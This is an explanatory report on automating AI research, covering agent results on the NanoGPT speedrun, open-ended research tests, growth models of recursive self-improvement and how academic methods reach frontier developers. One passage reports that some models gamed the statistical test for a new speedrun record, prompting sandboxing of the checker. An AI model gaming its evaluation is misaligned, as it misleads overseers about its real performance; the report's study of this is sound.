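The automated reviewer could in principle do that job. It gives higher scores to papers written with newer language models, and Lu and colleagues infer from this that future versions of the pipeline will be much more capable. On conference papers from 2025, which the reviewer could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as the human figure. Its mistakes were very different, though:

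| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that the reviewer would have rejected | 17% | 52% |

The human figures come from a different set of papers, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, this reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, and a pipeline that built on its own results would be especially vulnerable to accepting bad ones.

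### Agents that search over code

Other researchers have dropped the paper-writing step and concentrated on searching for better code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) describe an agent of this kind in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. Nearly all of them worked at Meta, and the paper lists Meta as the affiliation of Foerster and Raileanu too.

The agent starts from a working program. At each step, a language model edits a version of the program, the computer runs it, and the model summarises what happened. The agent then decides which version to work on next. By default, it has a 50% chance of picking a version that crashed and trying to repair it. Otherwise it tries to improve the best version so far. A cap on repairs stops it from using its whole budget on one broken program. This is the same outer loop as in algorithm discovery, except that the agent can rewrite an entire training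 program.

Zhao and colleagues tested these agents on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three over 21 successive records. The researchers turned 19 of the steps from one record to the next into tasks. In each task, the agent receives the program behind the old record and has to match the new record. It can also receive hints about what changed, as pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper.

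The measure is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (t_old − t_agent)/(t_old − t_new)

Here t_old and t_new are the training times of the two human records, and t_agent is the training time of the agent's program. If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent's program takes 9.5, the agent has recovered a quarter of the speedup.

The agents struggled to match the records even with detailed hints. The tests used models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Zhao and colleagues say an autonomous research agent must be able to reproduce known results, but that this isn't sufficient, since inventing an improvement is harder than implementing one from a description. Engineering was therefore still a serious obstacle to automating research in mid-2025.

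### The speedrun in 2026

Agents have become much better at this kind of work. Kahn (March 2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that autonomous agents run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, had carried out 700 experiments in two days.

By then the speedrun had reached 77 records and a time of 1.43 minutes, about 31 times faster than at the start. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, classified all the records in April. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, but found them similar to recent human contributions. One agent had noticed that the program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. It is unclear how much the people guided the agents, or how many attempts failed.

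METR estimated that shallow and moderate changes together accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Agents that never have a deep idea could therefore still make AI training considerably cheaper, if the gains carry over to larger models.

The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on another track of the contest, one that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and related settings. According to its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in spring 2026. The better one, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

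People may have supplied many of the ideas behind that result, because the agents could look up what other contestants had tried. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* cut off internet access and ran 18 models from the same starting point of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 by then. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are each model's best results, and the models ran for anywhere from less than a day to almost nine days.

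None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully, repeating borderline tests and returning to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions. Some models had gamed the statistical test for a new record in previous trials, so Prime Intellect put the agents in a sandbox and kept the checking program out of their reach. Its monitoring then found no cheating.

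The speedrun remains a small problem with an unusually clear score. In July, METR warned that agents might do well on textbook or toy problems but still be unable to improve frontier developers' highly optimised algorithms.

### Research without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions whose answers can't be graded with a single score. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether people can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable because the data has changed.

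An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for language-model fees, rented chips and full internet access. The original papers' lead authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering was not the reason, because the agents got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the agent software, which the researchers fixed. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

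The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the reviewers said their own early approaches had been similar. But the agents gave up on them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data, and settled for less ambitious claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other tried a few signals for its alarm, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

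Both agents could send drafts to a second copy of the model for review. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

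Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found more realistic data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same faults. In the main runs, the researchers found no sign that the agents had disguised their results to make them look better, and if anything, the agents reported failure too quickly.

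Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited what it would do in frontier AI research. Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 on the speedrun, so a stronger model might have done better here too.

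### What people still have to do

People chose the problem in all of these tests. They wrote The AI Scientist's templates and set the workshop's theme, the speedrun's target and the questions for Kirgis and colleagues' agents. Within those limits, agents can propose ideas, write code, run experiments and draft a paper with little help. They are much less reliable at judging whether an experiment answers the question, whether a failure is final and whether the result is worth having.

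This limits how far a pipeline can speed up research by itself, but the effect could still be large, because a person can supply the judgement and leave the engineering to the pipeline. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents may accelerate AI research without completing open-ended projects alone, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has already saved its researchers weeks of work on training a smaller model.

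Agents currently do best when someone has defined a score in advance, which gives capability research an advantage over safety research. Training speed is easy to score, but it is harder to define success at understanding or controlling a model's personality, which the original researchers studied partly for safety reasons. The advantage is only partial, because some safety problems, such as unlearning, also have scores that an agent can work towards.

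The advantage could shrink if AI systems learned to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could train better research agents by rewarding them for work that a reliable AI reviewer rates highly. Their own reviewer rejected both papers, as the experts did. But since both papers were bad, the test could not show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

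## When better research tools speed up their own improvement

A research tool that only saved people time would speed up AI research by a fixed proportion. If the tool also helped to build a better tool, the speed-up would grow. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they intend to use their models to develop the next ones.

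Eth and Davidson (2025) set out the worry in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine AI that can replace every researcher at a frontier developer. The company could run many copies at once, so it would soon have far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. They would look for better software, including network designs, training methods, data and scaffolds. Each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. Because this wouldn't require new chips, dangerous capabilities could arrive before governments and safety researchers were ready, and rules based on tracking hardware might miss the change.

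This scenario takes place inside a company, not at a university like Oxford. Academic research contributes by helping companies build such AI researchers, or by improving them afterwards.

### When progress accelerates

Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which weakens the loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher's two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

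Economists have a standard growth model for this. Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI a fixed amount of computing power can support, and let R stand for research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the effort goes to waste, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. When people do the research, R has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, as it has in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

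If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.4, β is about 0.36 and each doubling takes about 0.91 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, β is about 0.71 and each doubling takes about 1.16 times as long.

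| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.9 months | 12 months | 10.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 21.7 months | 12 months | 8.1 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 21.3 years | 10 years | 6.7 years |

There must be a limit to what software can achieve on fixed hardware, though nobody knows how far away it is, and r would fall towards zero as software approached it. The formula doesn't include this fall, so with r at 1.4 it gives an infinite number of doublings in less than 11 years.

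The transition could be abrupt even with an r below 1, because its speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI researchers achieved the first doubling in a month, an r of 0.7 would give roughly a 30-fold improvement within a year. They roughly estimate that AI now improves by about that much each year from software and hardware combined, but the 30-fold improvement would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

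### Level gains and rate gains

A discovery can contribute to this process by improving AI efficiency once (a level gain) or by making all later research more productive (a rate gain).

How much time a level gain saves depends on how fast efficiency is rising anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. At that pace, a discovery that makes all AI training 1% more efficient brings later systems forward by about 3.3 days (365 × ln(1.01)/ln(3)). A 10% gain brings them forward by about a month, and a doubling by about seven and a half months. This holds even if AI does all the research, because the gain moves the whole path of progress earlier without making it steeper.

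If a tool raises the pace of all AI progress by 1%, it saves between three and four days in the first year and the same in every later year.

Rate gains matter most if AI takes over the research, because a tool then keeps saving more time. Suppose a tool makes researchers 1% more productive while companies triple total research effort each year by hiring people and buying chips. The field would have had that extra 1% of effort 3.3 days later anyway, so in the growth model the tool never saves more than 3.3 days. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, hiring and new chips no longer add effort. With λ at 0.5, the tool then shortens the time to every later level of efficiency by about 0.5%, which is 18 days over ten years.

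A new loss function such as DiscoPOP improves capabilities once, unless it also improves the model that searches for the next one. DiscoGen could speed up later improvements, because an agent that practised on its tasks might become better at finding many kinds of algorithms. So far this is only a possibility, since the agents tested write worse algorithms than the human-written baseline. Both gains also depend on whether frontier developers adopt the result.

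Even an increase in the rate of progress can run out if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the first process's use by 90%, the total falls to 55% of what it was. If the first process needed no computing power at all, the total would still be 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI also starts to improve the second process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running a finished model more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Today's discovery agents depend on easy checks, so their work is more likely to produce a growth spurt than endless acceleration.

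### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is roughly the number of times that software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI:

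| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to current AI, but the estimate for it is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published in the field, which ignores any change in how skilled or well equipped they were. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. In image recognition, at least, the two have fallen at similar rates. OpenAI found that each halved about every 15 or 16 months.

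Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimates of r by judgement. The estimates leave out improvements made after the main training and new abilities that don't show up as lower costs. Each of these might double r, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

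A follow-up model by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In their simulations, AI researchers have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Much of this acceleration comes from an assumed initial jump that makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in its exact numbers.

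The final range in each analysis includes values above and below 1, and the adjustments are large enough to change the result from acceleration to slowdown. The historical record is therefore good evidence that the loop could accelerate, but it doesn't establish that it will.

### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In algorithm discovery, every score in the outer loop requires a training run. Frontier developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share them.

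Davidson and Houlden include this in their model by splitting research effort into thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

If C is fixed, only L grows, and r becomes αλ/β. With α at 0.5, for example, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 and the loop no longer accelerates. Their median of 1.2 already accounts for this effect.

This formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If the two are closer to complements, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress stalls even if λ/β is high. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to measure how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

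Another version of the objection is that many better algorithms may be useful only when developers also build larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in language-model pretraining, the long first stage of training, had raised efficiency by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI capabilities would reach a limit if computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. According to Davidson and Houlden, the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

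Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them over time. They add that researchers can often predict the result of a large experiment from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, stop them as soon as the result was clear, or concentrate on scaffolds and instructions, which need little training. These replies are plausible but incomplete. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments on small models may become less informative as the best models become more capable, and that the workarounds may themselves slow progress.

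Training time is a separate obstacle, because a frontier model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. On this view, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, as long as r stays above 1 after developers use part of each gain to shorten training.

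A direct test would give different research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies run this test but note that it would be expensive. Until somebody runs it, the objection makes an endless software explosion doubtful but doesn't rule out a few years of very fast progress.

If computing power is the bottleneck, as the objection holds, agents that produce more ideas add little to the loop, while methods that reduce the computing power needed for training or experiments could add a lot. The Oxford researchers work on both, through their discovery agents and through BOLD's search for training methods that need less computing power.

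### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues are nine economists, two of them at METR, which studies self-improvement in order to forecast how capable AI will become, as METR (2026) explains. They ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. People still do much of the research, so R does not simply rise in proportion to A, and the condition for acceleration needs two more factors:

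r × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

For r, they use a value of 1, based on estimates that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency multiplies by 2.7 (the constant e, which keeps the formula simple). For progress to accelerate by itself, the remaining factor must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% or so more productive.

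To estimate the actual gain, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When the earlier model came out, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about tenfold.

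Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain because it is self-reported. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The result also depends heavily on r. If r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8% per point, below the estimated 9%.

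Another way to estimate the same factor is to look at spending. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, an older estimate of how much greater capability is worth compared with running more copies. For the factor to reach 0.15, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI, but no company publishes this share.

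OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers' use of AI is rising quickly. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026), its median researcher used almost no paid agent time per day in February and about $600 worth by late August. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Both figures measure only how much the researchers use AI, so they would rise whether the agents were doing valuable research or people were giving them more low-value work.

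Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding tool Claude Code, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports, and each person produces about eight times as much code as before. That does not mean progress is eight times faster, since much of the extra code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A test of judgement is more relevant, because research pipelines still lack it. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had been level with people. All these measurements come from Anthropic, which sells the model.

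Frontier developers are already using AI to speed up their own work, with models and budgets that no university has. The feedback loop therefore doesn't need universities to start, which complicates the case against academic research. If academic research increased the rate of progress, it could still strengthen the loop, and that increase would matter more if the loop were closer to its threshold.

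### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reasons were that it would amplify other dangers or that AI would develop faster than people could understand and regulate it.

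The 80% figure does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through publications on self-improvement or automated research and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. People who already took the subject seriously were more likely to be invited and perhaps more likely to accept. Field and colleagues tried to include people who disagreed, and they do not claim a consensus in the field.

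Participants' reasons are more informative than the count. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents also failed at this a year later.

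Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of the participants with little concern about the risk were academics. One participant said anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Staff at frontier developers said their leaders encouraged such discussions.

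This difference is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier doubts prove wrong, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics have less to gain from exaggeration, but they see less of the latest work, and taking the idea seriously may hurt them professionally. The interviews took place before the companies published most of their 2026 figures, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

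## How academic results reach frontier developers

An academic discovery affects the pace of AI only if someone builds it into a capable model. The discovery can reach a company through a published paper, open code, or a researcher who takes a job there.

### Published algorithms

Frontier developers can copy methods from academic papers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from 2024. It credits 29 of them to companies and seven to academics. The academic ones include AdamW, the optimiser used to train both models, and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into the pieces that a language model reads.

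Academic results reach large models, although companies supplied most of the innovations on this list. Barnett could not examine closed models, and he left out the later stages of training, which include preference optimisation and most reinforcement learning. He also notes that developers tend to cite their own colleagues.

Universities can afford much of this research. The original AdamW experiments took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one H100 chip running at full speed could do in five hours. Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. The estimate leaves out failed attempts and, in many cases, later tests of whether a method still helps a large model.

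The computing required is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the number of calculations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation of this kind would need 10²⁴ calculations in 2028. BOLD's current allocation on Isambard would need about seven weeks at full speed to do that many, so the lab could manage only a few such projects a year.

### Whether gains on small models survive

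Academics usually test a method on small models, and its advantage may grow or shrink on large ones. Researchers measure this with the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs computing power C to reach a certain loss, the gain is

f(C) = C / (computing power the new method needs to reach the same loss)

A language model's loss tends to fall towards a floor as computing power rises, and the distance from the floor is roughly proportional to C^(−α). A larger exponent α means that the loss falls faster. If the old and new methods have exponents α₁ and α₂, then

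f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α₁ is 0.08 and α₂ is 0.10, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the gain about four times as large. If the new method has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks as computing power increases and eventually disappears.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured these exponents by training small language models. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one target loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower, harder target.

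They then extrapolated to the computing power of leading models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" rule for better balancing model size and training data contributed 3.7. Together, these account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other changes that the researchers tested themselves, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, had similar effects at every scale and added little.

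Companies produced both large changes. But the experiments in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 11 hours on one H100 at full speed. A university could have run them, but it might not have recognised how important the result was. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look modest on small models, and some might even look harmful.

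Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some direct evidence of this. They separated "compute-independent" advances, which help at any scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which mainly help large models. They then tested examples of both on two sizes of a small language model. The compute-independent methods together produced a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly at baseline.

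How much progress depends on scale is still uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation, and better tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical analysis of published models, found that changes in the exponents had contributed almost nothing to progress. But newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. If so, a lab with little computing power might find more methods that work at small scale.

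Whether a method depends on compute also matters for safety. If BOLD published a compute-dependent method, a frontier developer would gain more from it than a university safety group would. A compute-independent method would help both by the same factor, and the safety group could then study models it previously could not afford to train.

### What happened to new optimisers

Optimisers are a good test of transfer because discovery agents can invent them and researchers have compared many at several model sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW against ten other optimisers, including several that their inventors had described as twice as fast. Much of that reported speedup came from comparing against a badly tuned AdamW. In one common training recipe, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update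 to the model's weights, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternative optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. If efficiency triples every year, a 1.4-fold gain would make later systems arrive almost four months sooner, and a 1.1-fold gain about one month sooner. An estimate based only on the small models would have overstated the effect on capabilities by a factor of about 3.5, and frontier models have far more than 1.2 billion parameters.

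One of the ten was Lion, which Google researchers discovered through automated search. After careful tuning, Lion and the other optimisers that treat each parameter separately were about as fast as AdamW. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Lion's type of optimiser could beat AdamW on small models trained with large batches of data, but lost this advantage as the models grew. Another optimiser, MARS, still beat AdamW at 720 million parameters.

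Small differences in method can change these results. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how researchers tune AdamW can move the measured factor by 0.2 to 0.3, about as much as the whole decline from 1.4 to 1.1. Its analysis still favours an advantage that is real at moderate scale and then fades, possibly to zero.

Developers do sometimes adopt a new optimiser. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the notable exception to the industry's reliance on AdamW. Its developers used a variant of Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest on a tiny model. Discovery agents now also work on that contest and could find Muon's successor.

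### Adoption of the Oxford algorithms

DiscoPOP is the clearest case of an algorithm from Foerster's lab being adopted elsewhere. The search that produced it tested every candidate on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it started out closer to practical use than most academic methods. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open training tool, lists DiscoPOP among more than a dozen loss functions. Users can switch to it by changing one setting, although standard Direct Preference Optimization remains the default.

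DiscoPOP's place on the list shows that it is easy to use, but not how many people use it. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer trained a released model with DiscoPOP, Discovered Policy Optimisation or any other FLAIR algorithm. Developers of closed models publish little about their training, so one may have done so privately. Even if one did, frontier models would probably be much the same without DiscoPOP, because its measured advantage was small and the other loss functions on the list are easy substitutes.

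### Faster simulators and open code

Code can spread further than an algorithm because it lets other people run their own experiments, as with the Oxford group's work on fast simulators. In reinforcement learning, the agent's neural network used to run on a graphics processor while the simulated world ran on an ordinary processor. The computer had to pass data between them at every step, which wasted most of the graphics processor's time. With JAX, a programming framework from Google, researchers can write the world and the agent in the same code and run thousands of copies of both on the graphics processor.

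Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that experiments at academic scale now run about 1,000 times faster, and that questions that once needed a data centre now need only a few graphics processors. For example, the search behind Discovered Policy Optimisation simulated about 645 billion time steps in two days on four processors, or 3.7 million a second. At a thousandth of that speed, it would have taken five and a half years.

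The figure of 1,000 is Foerster's own, and it applies to worlds simple enough to program for a graphics processor, not to training language models. Small labs gained the most, since frontier developers could already fill a data centre with ordinary processors. Fast simulators have probably helped universities catch up in reinforcement learning more than they have sped up frontier developers. They would still affect capabilities if one of the extra academic experiments produced a rule that frontier developers wanted.

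### How a benchmark becomes a training environment

Task suites can have a more direct effect. A benchmark and a training environment need nearly the same parts, namely a task, a place to work on it and a program that scores the result. In a training environment, researchers use the score to update the model instead of only recording it, as they would in a benchmark.

As Goldie and colleagues propose, a company could use DiscoGen to train an agent's language model, with the meta-test score of each algorithm the agent produces as the training signal. They ask developers not to train on the DiscoBench test tasks, but nobody can enforce this once the files are public.

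Companies can also add to DiscoGen. Separating out one more editable module roughly doubles the number of tasks in a field, and adding a dataset nearly triples it. A frontier developer could therefore add its own training code and private data to make the agent practise on the systems it most wants to improve. The public version is less suitable for this because most of its fields have little to do with frontier models.

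Computing power is one obstacle, since every reward requires at least one full training run. If each attempt took an hour on one chip and the agent needed 100,000 attempts, the total would be almost three times the computing time that Goldie and colleagues used for the whole DiscoGen project. A frontier developer could do this in 20 hours with 5,000 chips, and so could BOLD if it obtained the computing power it hopes for.

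It is also unclear how far practice on these tasks would carry over. Goldie and colleagues compared language models' rankings across tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that is good at one kind of discovery is only somewhat more likely to be good at another. This variety makes DiscoGen a better training environment, but it also suggests that success on small academic tasks may not predict performance inside a frontier developer well.

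There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has trained a model on DiscoGen. If one did, the rate of progress could increase.

### People who work in both places

Researchers carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which small results are worth testing on a large model.

Foerster has moved between universities and companies throughout his career, spending time at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during his doctorate and then working at Facebook AI Research. In September 2024 he returned to Meta part-time to help build a team working on multi-agent approaches to general intelligence. He kept running his Oxford lab. He told Cashin-Garbutt that the aim was to "leapfrog" closed companies' generative AI with new approaches. He also said he missed working closely on hard problems and wanted to support open science, which he believed Meta's research division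 practised on a large scale.

This is strong evidence that the Oxford lab is directly connected to Meta, which trains large models, but it does not show that a particular Oxford result ended up in a Meta product. Knowledge can also flow the other way, since an academic who works at a company learns which methods still work at scale.

Recursive Superintelligence, a company working on self-improving AI, is another connection. Jeff Clune, who co-supervised The AI Scientist with Foerster, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he recently co-founded the company. Rocktäschel, whom Oxford's Department of Engineering Science lists among BOLD's core leaders, also has a role there. Recursive can learn what these researchers know without waiting for a paper. Its purpose is also much closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in BOLD's published programme, so these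 researchers may matter more here than any algorithm they have published.

Less is known about the lab's graduates. The DiscoPOP paper lists its lead researcher, Chris Lu, at both FLAIR and Sakana AI, the lab's partner on The AI Scientist. One case cannot show where graduates usually go, and a fair count would include those who stayed in universities or joined safety groups. Each move also has less effect than it seems to, because a company that failed to hire one Oxford graduate would usually hire someone else. The effect depends on how much better the graduate is than the next candidate.

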